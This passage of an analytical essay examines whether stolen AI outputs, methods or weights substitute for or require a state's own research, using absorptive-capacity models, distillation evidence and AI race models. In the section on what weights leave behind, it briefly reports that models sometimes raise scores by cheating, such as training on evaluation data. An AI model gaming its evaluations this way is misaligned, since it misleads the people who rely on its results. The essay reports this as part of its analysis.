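| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
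| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

All four students learned from the same teacher, but only the larger ones came close to its scores. A thief who wants to get close to the teacher therefore needs a good model to start with. Alibaba had published Qwen2.5, so anyone could have used it without doing the research that produced it. The larger students' higher scores look like absorptive capacity in a model instead of a company, but the table doesn't show that they gained more from the distillation, because it gives only final scores and they were presumably better beforehand too.

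For a single skill, distillation may even help the less capable laboratory more. Interconnects says that a small amount of data from the leading model can bring massive gains in an area where a developer doesn't yet have a full training process. A developer that has one can produce much of the improvement itself. In that case, theft substitutes for research on the narrow skill, even if building a model that is good at everything takes both.

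Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but its report doesn't give the size of those gains. Measuring the effect directly would require training a Chinese company's model twice, with and without the stolen answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

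### Why Chinese models are close behind

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on what they compare. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average gap since 2023 at about seven months, and Lohn said in April 2026 that Chinese models had tended to be about half a year behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. That figure is relevant because Chinese companies make the leading open models, but it isn't a comparison of the two countries.

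Individual releases can look even closer to the frontier. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that K3 seems to have caught up on some tests but argues that the tests are misleading. Interconnects agrees that Chinese laboratories' approach to tests makes their models look a little closer to the frontier than they are.

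Chinese companies have managed this with far less compute. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74% and China's at 14%. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, blamed distillation for foreign models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

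Distillation can't fully explain a lag this short, because a company needs access to a model before it can collect the model's answers, and then it has to train on them. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. K3 may well have learned from older versions of Claude, but a company that only imitated older models would have trouble matching a new one.

Chinese laboratories also do original research. DeepSeek developed a way to shrink the memory a model needs for a long conversation, and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute and scores each answer against other answers to the same question. These inventions show that DeepSeek has the skill to make good use of stolen outputs. They do less to explain how far Chinese laboratories lag behind American ones, because American companies can read about them and use them too. Epoch AI doubts that inventing or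 copying methods gives laboratories with little compute much of an advantage over those with more, and thinks distillation is more likely to. It also suspects that the lag has stayed roughly constant because the difference in compute has. Smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres have also helped Chinese laboratories keep up.

The companies that Anthropic accuses of taking outputs include some of China's most inventive laboratories. This could be because research makes outputs more valuable, or because a shortage of chips pushed the same companies both to invent methods that need fewer chips and to take answers from American models. As Cassiman and Veugelers warned about Belgian manufacturers, firms can do two things together even if neither makes the other more valuable.

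A better test would compare laboratories that do both research and distillation, only one of them, or neither. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be an example of research without distillation. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that ByteDance's founder forbade researchers to distil rival models, and adds that several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation have since overtaken it. This suggests that outputs help a company with good researchers. But ByteDance may have fallen behind for other reasons, and there is no well-known case of a laboratory that built a leading model by distillation with hardly any research of its own. Without such a case, we can't tell whether outputs help strong laboratories more than weak ones.

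Better security might soon provide more evidence. EconoTimes reports that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99%, according to early results Anthropic gave in October 2026. If distillation is as important as CNAS believes, Chinese models trained after that should fall further behind, unless their developers turn to other American models or to open ones. If Beren is right, the lag should hardly change. It is too early to tell, since training takes months. If the developers respond by paying many more human experts, this will show that stolen outputs had been replacing that part of their research.

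### When know-how becomes a file

Lohn points out that China has benefited from stealing blueprints, but that stealing the knowledge needed to turn them into working systems is more helpful. Lohn also warns that organisations that hand work to AI agents are turning know-how that people used to keep in their heads into files that an intruder can copy. Agents are most useful when they have plenty of information, and some people already use software that records every conversation with an AI system word for word and sorts it by topic.

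By itself, this only lets a thief steal more. In the absorption model, it raises the share of a rival's knowledge that leaks out. It may or may not also lower δ, the difficulty of using what leaks, and the two changes affect a weak thief very differently. Kamien and Zang's formula shows the difference for two states that do 1 and 4 units of research.

| What changes | Usable knowledge at r = 1 | Usable knowledge at r = 4 |
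|---|---|---|
| Nothing (X = 10, δ = 0.5) | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| The thief can take twice as much (X = 20, δ = 0.5) | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| What it takes is easier to use (X = 10, δ = 0.1) | 7.15 | 8.21 |

Even if the thief can take twice as much, the state that does more research can still use twice as much stolen material as the other state. If that material becomes easier to use, the advantage shrinks to about 15%.

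For δ to fall, the files would have to contain what engineers know, including what they tried and abandoned. People rarely write this down, but an agent that runs experiments can record every failure. Still, a company has no reason to document what its agents don't need. If senior engineers still step in when a training run goes badly wrong, their judgement may go unrecorded.

A thief may also need people, or a capable AI model, to adapt the know-how to different equipment. Instructions for fixing a fault in one company's data centre, for example, may depend on its chips and internal software. The thief also has to find the useful pages among millions of others, a problem that Chinese intelligence reportedly had with stolen data long before companies used AI agents. All this has to happen before the methods go out of date.

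These conditions are easier to meet for AI than for Lohn's example of lithography machines. An engineer repairing one may rely on manual skill and on parts that only a few suppliers make. Training a model mostly involves code, data and decisions about experiments, which agents can record almost completely. A thief with those records would still need chips to run experiments.

A thief that copied an agent's instructions and stored records, and ran them with a comparable model, might also be able to ask the agent why the engineers had changed a setting or abandoned a method. The answers would be only as good as the records and the model, but a spy with a photographed blueprint had no way to ask it such questions.

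## Whether a stolen model can supply the missing research capacity

A thief who can question a stolen model about its maker's methods can also ask it to invent new ones. In the historical cases, thieves had to supply the expertise themselves, because a stolen jet engine can't design jet engines. Frontier AI models already do some of the work of designing AI models. If they can do enough of it, a theft might deliver the research capacity that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm needed before it could learn from others. The argument has four steps:

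1. Frontier models can do much of the research that produces better AI models.
2. That ability is contained in the weights.
3. A thief can run enough copies of the model.
4. So stealing the weights gives a thief the research base that absorptive-capacity theory says it must already have.

### Multiplying researchers or replacing them

A model can help with research by making human researchers more productive or by working without them. If r is a state's own research, the two kinds of help combine as

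research capacity = m × r + c

where m is how many times more productive the model makes the state's researchers, and c is the research it does with no expert in charge. The table puts this capacity in place of r in Kamien and Zang's formula. Absorption is moderately difficult (δ = 0.5), and the rest of the rival's knowledge, X, is 10. One state has almost no research of its own and the other has a lot.

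| What the stolen model does | Usable knowledge at r = 0.01 | Usable knowledge at r = 4 | What the extra research adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| Doubles researchers' productivity (m = 2, c = 0) | 0.22 | 4.47 | 4.25 |
| Also does 4 units of research alone (m = 2, c = 4) | 3.17 | 5.48 | 2.31 |

A stolen model that only makes researchers more productive leaves the stronger state with 20 times as much usable knowledge as the weaker one, and researchers become more valuable than before. If the model can also work alone, the ratio falls to less than two and researchers become less valuable. The same theft can therefore complement a state's own research or substitute for it, depending on how much the model can do by itself. The four-step argument holds only if c is large.

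### How much AI research models can do

The most direct measurement is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments and interpret the results. Its eight problems are typical of AI development. A sample problem, left out of the test, is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages.

The model being tested described each experiment in words to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote all the code, ran it on a single H100 chip and reported the results. Because Opus 4.8 did the programming for every model, differences in scores reflected the choice of experiments rather than coding skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.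 At least two experts attempted each problem, also using Opus 4.8 and under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much chip time as the best human attempt to reach the same score, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

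The quality of the models' final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had 540 of the models' submissions classified, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either. 92% of their submissions tuned or combined known methods, and the rest modified a known method. The problems may have rewarded careful use of existing ideas, which is a large part of AI research but probably not all of it.

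Opus 4.8 was about as efficient when it wrote the code itself as when it instructed a separate copy to write it, and working alone cost half as much. A thief with one capable model therefore probably wouldn't need to steal another to write the code.

Evidence from whole companies covers more kinds of research but is harder to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. On a logarithmic scale, the loss on unseen OpenAI code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

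Progress should speed up if models are doing more of the research, but it can also speed up for other reasons. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Pretraining loss also leaves out a lot because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training.

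The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put more weight on a METR estimate for Anthropic. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

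This estimate is open to a similar objection. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. The second may have happened just because Anthropic adopted the same training method later.

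If the figure of 1.7 is right, it is evidence that m is well above 1. But it describes a company full of experienced researchers, so it is weak evidence of what the models would achieve without them. In a survey that METR (2026) cites from Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, only 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. Later models are better, but nobody has published a measurement of a laboratory that runs without researchers.

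Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all its human ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A state with stolen weights and no researchers faces a similar choice. If the forecast is right, c would be higher than anything a state could get by hiring people, at least if the state had as many chips as the company.

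### What the weights leave behind

Some of this ability is clearly in the weights. Jaffe and Sherburn worked outside Anthropic and gave Opus 5.5 only a standard program that lets a model alternate between reasoning and acting. They say they made limited efforts to improve the model's performance. A thief could probably write or download a similar program.

But they also supplied a lot that a company's staff would normally provide. Each problem took about 30 hours on average to design and build. The model received written instructions, suitable data, and an accurate score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. It never had to decide which problem was worth solving. Most of those 30 hours went into work that a state without researchers would have trouble doing.

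Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this by withholding the scoring method on four problems. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The human experts had known how they would be scored, so the 0.54 doesn't show how the model compares with experts in the same position. The model often built its own test from public data that resembled what it expected to face. A stolen model could do this too, but the thief would lack the private tests that a leading company has developed over years.

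Those tests are files, as are the company's training data, code and records of failed experiments. An intruder who can reach the weights might reach these files too, particularly if Lohn is right that companies are putting more of their know-how into machine-readable form. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the ability being in the weights alone, because a thief could also succeed by stealing the weights and enough of the surrounding files.

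The staff who direct the models are harder to copy than the models themselves. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. A company's researchers can catch such mistakes, but a state without researchers might spend months building on an improvement that was only due to chance.

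Models also sometimes raise their scores by cheating, for example by training on the data meant for checking their work. An audit found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, but Jaffe and Sherburn think this is partly due to their own careful writing of the instructions and problems. A thief without experts would have to learn to write them as carefully.

A thief who can't judge ideas can test them faster in AI research than in weapons research. Soviet physicists spent years on an American hydrogen bomb design that could never have worked. Within days or weeks, a bad training method usually produces a model that scores worse, so a state that knows little about AI can reject the method if the test is good. The state still has to pay for the compute used in each failed attempt.

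Researchers also affect whether AI improvement can sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model of AI research to find when improvements to AI would speed up further improvements enough to continue without people. This happens under most of the model's assumptions if AI directs all the experiments and no money goes to human researchers, but under far fewer if a third of research spending still goes to people. A thief with no researchers also spends nothing on them, but the calculation assumes that the AI models can do everything the researchers did.

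### Running copies and running experiments

The third step of the argument is about running the model, which earlier calculations suggest is fairly easy for a state. The roughly 130 recent chips that could run Kimi K3 for 10,000 analysts could instead run 10,000 automated researchers, if they used as many tokens as the analysts.

These researchers would also need chips for their experiments. If each had one H100, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, they would use 10,000 H100s, equivalent to about 4,000 recent NVIDIA chips. The experiments would then take roughly 30 times as much compute as running the model. Even if the stolen model needed ten times as much compute to run as K3, the experiments would still take three times as much as the model. Experiments at leading companies are often far too large for a single chip.

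The argument therefore leaves out the chips needed to test ideas. A thief could run thousands of copies of an excellent researcher and still make little progress, because the copies would be waiting for chips, and adding more copies wouldn't help much. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that their efficiency figures are for experiments run one after another, where each result can guide the next. A thousand copies that each run one experiment at the same time get only one round of learning.

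A thief can replace some experiments with more thinking by the stolen model. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer before each experiment, it started predicting results and deciding in advance when to abandon a run. It used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost rose by 53% and the improvement could have been due to chance. This might help a thief that is slightly short of chips, but probably not one with a tenth of its rival's chips.

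China's shortage of computing power is large, at least at individual sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China, for Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count and measure its cooling units, estimated how much heat those units could remove, and worked out how much power the buildings could supply to computers. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

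That is plenty for running a stolen model. If each copy needed 32 H100s, as K3 does, the site could hold about 2,500 copies, each handling many conversations at once. This estimate is rough because the H100 comparison measures a chip's speed, not its memory. But training a new frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a single large training run could occupy the whole site, leaving no chips for the experiments that should come before it.

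Horinger is only part of China's supply. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million chips of the two types that Cottier and Bye think the site uses. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of a story in the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as NVIDIA, and considers it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

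Rented foreign chips might suit a state that has stolen a model, because the model can design experiments in one place and the chips can run them in another. Putting the stolen weights on a foreign company's computers would be reckless, but the state could keep them at home and send out only the experiments. The foreign provider might learn something about the methods being tested, which is less incriminating than the stolen file.

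### Chips as the complement of theft

Even if the stolen model could do all the research, the thief's compute would affect how far it lagged behind the leader. Suppose that the leader's research is also fully automated, so that the two sides differ only in compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a model of how a follower catches up in AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. Under that assumption, the thief's pace as a fraction of the leader's, ρ, is the square root of its relative compute, and with evenly spaced thefts its average lag is again (1−ρ)τ/2. The table assumes one theft every 12 months.

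| Thief's compute compared with the leader's | Pace, ρ | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| One fourteenth, as at Horinger and Colossus 2 | 0.27 | 4.4 months |
| About a fifth, as for China and the United States in 2025 | 0.43 | 3.4 months |
| Equal | 1.00 | None |

A thief that made no progress between thefts would be six months behind on average. A stolen model that could do research would shorten that lag by only 1.6 months for a thief with a fourteenth of the leader's compute, but would eliminate it for a thief with as much compute as the leader. The figures probably understate the lag for thieves with less compute, because the leader's newer models would also be better researchers, so its advantage would grow between thefts. Gan assumes that this effect becomes very strong, and in his example research productivity rises tenfold as models advance from automating the engineering work to surpassing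 the best human scientists.

If models can do the research and a thief can get that ability by stealing them, the thief mainly needs to own chips beforehand. Chips and a stolen model are strong complements for a state with no researchers, because chips for experiments are worth little without a model to design the experiments, and the model is worth much more with chips than without. The complementarity is weaker for a state with many researchers, who can use the chips without a stolen model. At present, models can do only part of the research. They design small, well-defined experiments better than experts do, but the evidence that they can run a research programme consists mostly of forecasts.

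In the fictional scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), China steals the weights of an American company's model at a time when such models are doing much of the company's AI research. China already has a strong AI company, and its government has been gathering the country's chips at one site. Because China has both researchers and compute, readers can't tell which one made the theft useful. A thief with a similar data centre but no AI company would have better illustrated the four-step argument.

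The scenario isn't evidence that such a theft would work, even if its forecasts turn out to be accurate. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both comparisons test the scenario's predictions about AI progress, not what a thief could do with a stolen model.

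Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon built a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and possibly its weights as well. Having the weights matters most to a thief with few chips, who could use those chips for experiments instead of first needing a full training run to get an automated researcher.

A state can't always buy the compute it needs. Export controls, for example, restrict China's access to the best chips. A government that wants to make its own chips needs designers, factories and people who know how to run them, and much of that know-how is tacit. A stolen model might help with the designs, but for now it can't replace a factory's equipment. The need for domestic research would then move from AI to chipmaking, where stolen designs did little for East Germany.

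## How the answer changes predictions about theft and AI races

Forecasting an AI race requires an assumption about how much stolen technology a state can use. *Industrial espionage*, a briefing from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), treats theft as a replacement for research, so a state that steals an innovation can spend the money it saves on something else. If theft requires research instead, the forecast changes in at least five ways.

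| Question | If theft replaces research | If theft requires research |
|---|---|---|
| Who steals most? | States far behind, which have the most to gain | States with enough expertise to use what they take |
| Does theft close the gap? | Yes, even if the thief does little research | Only as fast as the thief's research allows |
| Can a lead last without perfect security? | Only if thefts are rare | Yes, over a rival that does little research |
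| Do limits on chips and talent make theft less valuable? | No | Yes |
| Does the victim do less research? | Yes, whoever the thief is | Mainly if the thief can use the technology to compete |

These are rough predictions, and some of them turn out to be wrong once someone writes down a model.

### Distant laggards or near peers

A state far behind its rival has a lot to steal but can use little of it, while a near peer could use what it stole but already knows most of it. Suppose a thief has learned some percentage of its rival's knowledge through its own research and steals the rest. Kamien and Zang's formula gives the share of the stolen knowledge that the thief can use, and the next table shows the resulting gain as a percentage of the rival's total knowledge.

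| Difficulty of absorption δ | Thief starts with 10% | Thief starts with 33% | Thief starts with 50% | Thief starts with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 67 | 50 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

If technology needs no absorbing, the most backward state gains the most from theft. At an absorption difficulty of 0.5, the state that gains the most has a third of its rival's knowledge. That share rises with difficulty, but in this formula it never exceeds half. Absorptive capacity can explain why the most backward states would steal little, but not why near peers would steal the most. Competition probably helps explain Akoto's finding that states tend to spy on countries with similarly complex products.

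Competition could make a small gain very valuable. A near peer that gains only 5% of its rival's knowledge might overtake it, while a distant state that gains 19% would still be far behind. People seem to try hardest when a race is close. In a laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), pairs of people competed for a patent, and average effort was highest when they were tied. But the experiment measured spending on research, and governments may not treat spying the same way.

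Whether AI theft replaces domestic research or requires it depends on what is stolen. Weights have a low δ for a state that only wants to run the model, so the country most eager to steal them might be one with a large data centre and no leading AI company. Stolen methods should appeal more to countries that already train large models. A company that watches only for its closest competitors could therefore protect its methods from the likely thieves but overlook the countries most interested in its weights.

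### Catching up or keeping the same distance

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that an American project to build superintelligence faces a dilemma because rivals could close the gap by theft, quickly and at minimal cost. Other states may keep pace with the project by stealing from it, or attack it before it succeeds if they can't.

This argument doesn't require the rival to have its own research or chips. The omission matters less because the paper limits the race to well-resourced states with AI companies and data centres, and its main example of a rival is China. But if a rival needs its own research to use what it steals, there is a third possibility, in which it steals successfully, fails to use most of what it stole, and falls behind anyway. It would then have the same reason to attack as a rival that had stolen nothing, so leaks from the project wouldn't make war less likely.

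Gan models the follower explicitly. In simplified form, the equation is

follower's progress = r + λG

where r is the progress that comes from the follower's own research, G is the gap between the leader's capability and the follower's, and λ is the share of that gap that closes each month through diffusion. Diffusion means the transfer of knowledge from the leader, which would include theft. Gan writes λ as δ, but it is a speed and not a difficulty of absorption.

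The follower's gains from copying and from research add together, so a follower that did no research would still close the same share of the gap every month. In Gan's full model, copying the leader also makes the follower's later research more productive by raising its capability, but the follower never needs research in order to copy.

Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because there is less to copy as the gap shrinks, so the follower has to close the last part of it mostly by itself. These assumptions imply that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured that percentage, and the assumptions behind it are judgements by the AI Futures Project.

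If absorption takes research, the two parts should multiply:

follower's progress = r + λ × (r/r₀) × G

where r₀ is the follower's present research. A follower that halves its research now also halves what it absorbs. The two versions are identical until something changes, so data on a follower that keeps its research constant can't tell them apart. The next table compares them, using the simplest case in Gan's paper, in which the progress from the follower's own research stays constant over time.

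| Change to the follower | Eventual lag behind a moving leader, if the parts add | The same, if they multiply | Time to catch a leader that stops, if the parts add | The same, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Diffusion halved | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 16.4 months | 16.4 months |
| Own research halved | 6.8 months | 13.5 months | 16.4 months | 24.0 months |
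| No own research | 7.5 months | Grows without limit | Never, but closes 80% of the gap in a year | Never, and closes none of it |

If the parts add, a government could dismiss all its AI researchers and end up 7.5 months behind instead of six. Such a small loss is hard to believe for a country that wants to build its own models. If the parts multiply, dismissing the researchers would eventually take the country out of the race.

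The follower doesn't catch a leader that keeps moving at the same pace in either version. It settles at a fixed distance behind, and copying can't carry it past the leader, because once the gap is zero there is nothing left to copy. So even an additive model can predict that theft mostly keeps a follower the same distance behind. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that theft closes gaps, which fits stolen weights better, since a state that can run the leader's best model has closed the gap on that day, at least in the quality of the model it can use.

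### How good security has to be

Whether the parts add or multiply, a leader can stay ahead with imperfect security, and halving diffusion doubles the follower's eventual lag from six months to 12. The two versions differ when the leader's security is poor. If the parts add, the leader is only 7.5 months ahead of a state without researchers and can extend that lead only by improving security. If they multiply, that state can't keep up even if it reads all of the leader's internal documents.

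A steady flow is a reasonable model of how methods leak, through one conversation or stolen message at a time, but weights leak all at once. If a state that does no research steals weights about once every ten months, at irregular intervals, it is about ten months behind on average. Security that halved its chance of success would double both the average time between thefts and the average lag. The leader would still lose its whole lead in model quality each time a theft succeeded, so a government that needs to be ahead on a particular day can't rely on the average lag.

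A follower's reliance on diffusion also affects how quickly it can catch a leader that stops. Gan compares followers that are all six months behind. One that gets 81% of its progress from diffusion needs 12 months to catch up, one that gets 41% needs 7.6 months, and one that relies entirely on its own research needs six. A government considering a pause in AI development therefore has more time before a rival catches up if that rival mainly copies.

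Gan uses this to estimate how long an agreement to pause could last. Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the later a follower secretly restarted its research, the faster it would catch the leader. In the paper's main example, the countries stop paying for enough monitoring once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. The simple version used for the table gives about 17 months if research and diffusion add, but less than ten months if they multiply, because the follower's growing research capacity then also speeds up its copying. An absorptive follower is more dangerous than an additive one when its research capacity is growing, though less dangerous when it is short of that capacity.

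### Limits on chips and talent

If a follower's progress is the sum of its own research and diffusion, restricting its research doesn't affect its copying. Gan finds that when the catch-up time is twice the lead, cutting either the follower's research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. If research and diffusion multiply instead, the research cut adds 1.3 months, because the follower also becomes worse at using what it copies, while the diffusion cut still adds 0.6 months.

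Whether stolen technology replaces domestic research or requires it could change a government's priorities. In Gan's full model, cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter, which represents hardware restrictions, delays catch-up by 1.5 months. Halving diffusion, which represents better security around algorithms, delays it by 2.9 months. Security seems to do more, but the cut in diffusion is also twice as large, and the paper doesn't model what either policy would cost. In the simple version of the model, the same cut in research speed delays catch-up by 1.8 months if research and diffusion are added together and by four months if they are multiplied. A government that assumed they add would undervalue chip controls if they actually multiply.

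Both versions leave out a more direct effect of chips, which is that a state needs them to use stolen methods or stolen weights. Under Gan's equation, a follower with no chips would still close about a tenth of the gap every month.

Limits on talent affect the use of stolen methods much more than the use of stolen models. If a government persuaded experienced researchers not to move to a rival country, that country would probably get less out of stolen methods, but it could still run a stolen model with good software engineers.

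Chip controls might cause more theft while making each theft less valuable. Yoo and Lee found a link between export sanctions and cyberespionage, and a state that can't buy enough chips for its own training runs has an obvious reason to steal a model that is already trained. A rise in attempted thefts after new controls would therefore be poor evidence that the controls had failed.

### Does the victim give up research?

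Chen and colleagues model two firms. Firm A can do research and turn a breakthrough into a product. Firm B can only turn a breakthrough into a product, so it needs a stolen one. A doesn't know whether the breakthrough is possible, and it becomes more pessimistic the longer it searches without success. It gives up when the expected reward no longer covers the cost of searching.

B's spying makes A give up sooner, because B might get the product to market first. A is then less likely to make a breakthrough that B could steal, so B has less reason to spy. The firms settle where these two effects balance.

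The effect on research can be large. Suppose the costs and speeds are those in one of Chen and colleagues' numerical examples, the winner's reward is 2, and A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the breakthrough is possible. If A is sure that nobody is spying, it searches until it thinks that chance has fallen to 32%. If it is sure that somebody is spying, it stops at 47%, which cuts its overall chance of making the breakthrough from 27% to 5%. In equilibrium, A would be unsure whether anyone is spying, so the fall would be smaller.

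B does no research, but it has a kind of absorptive capacity because it can develop what it steals. The equations imply that A gives up sooner if B develops technology faster, since B is then a more dangerous competitor and has more reason to spy. Chen and colleagues explain this in their discussion, but a proposition summarising their results states the opposite. If the discussion is right, a thief that can't use what it steals should do little to discourage its victim.

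The form of the theft also affects A's research. In the main model, a successful spy sees everything A learns from then on. In another version, B can break in only once and has to choose when, since there is nothing to steal if it goes too early and A has already finished if it goes too late. The threat of a single break-in delays A's research but doesn't reduce the total amount. Chen and colleagues also find that A searches for longer if the spy is an independent hacker, who can sell the secret to B or be paid by A to keep it from B.

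When both firms can spy, the outcome is harder to predict. Stupak (2023), in *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races*, models a race in which competitors can hack each other over time. Hacking could raise or lower total investment and the firms' expected profits, and the final product may even be better. Investment could fall in such a race because a firm that expects to lose its discoveries has less reason to make them. But in older models of research races, reviewed by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms that fall behind can become discouraged. The chance to catch up through theft might keep those firms in the race, which could raise investment.

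Kawashige (2011), in *Strategic investment in information security of firms*, shows why better security might not restore research. Two competing firms do research to cut their production costs, and some of each firm's discoveries leak to the other, which can use them without cost or effort. One firm might find a cheaper way to make a phone's circuit board and the other a cheaper way to make its case. If only one firm improves its security, it has more reason to do research, but if both improve it equally, both do less research. Each firm then misses out on the other's discoveries, so its costs are higher and it sells fewer phones, which makes a further saving on each phone worth less.

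That result depends on the firms absorbing leaks without effort. If they could use only a little of what leaked, they would lose little when the leaks stopped. Security would then have a smaller effect on their research in either direction.

Other models examine the damage to a whole economy. Friedman, Mack-Crane and Hammond (2013), in *Cyber-enabled Competitive Data Theft*, treat theft as a cause of slower growth rather than the loss of an asset. In their simulations, the long-run harm to investment in innovation can depend on the industry, the kind of data stolen and the kind of protection, so a measure that helps one industry may do nothing for another. *Power and Predation in Cyberspace* (2015) compares thieves and victims to predators and prey, and suggests that persistent theft could shrink the victim's capacity to innovate. That would also hurt a thief with no research of its own,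 because it would have less to steal later.

The historical evidence fits the idea that theft reduces the victim's research when the thief is a competitor. Research fell at the American firms in Kao and Tadepalli's study, but patenting did not fall in West Germany, whose companies hardly competed with East Germany's. American AI companies compete with the Chinese companies they accuse of distillation, so they could lose revenue that would have paid for research. A government in a military race might instead spend more if it thought a rival had just stolen its lead.

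### Races without theft and games full of it

Some models of AI races leave out theft. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a table of payoffs before arguing against it. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, even though both would get more if neither raced than if both did.

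Theft can change this. Suppose a side that holds back can steal the racer's technology with probability q, and that a successful theft leaves both sides as well off as if both had raced. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 2q on average. If q is more than one half, this is less than 3, so neither side gains by racing while the other holds back. Each would still race if it expected the other to, but mutual restraint could now last. *The Manhattan Trap* also concludes that states should hold back if they trust each other to do the same, but its argument rests on the dangers of the race itself.

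This hopeful result holds only if a state that has held back from AI research can use what it steals. If it can't, q is effectively zero, and racing is again the better choice for both sides. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the figure of one half isn't a forecast of how much theft would be enough.

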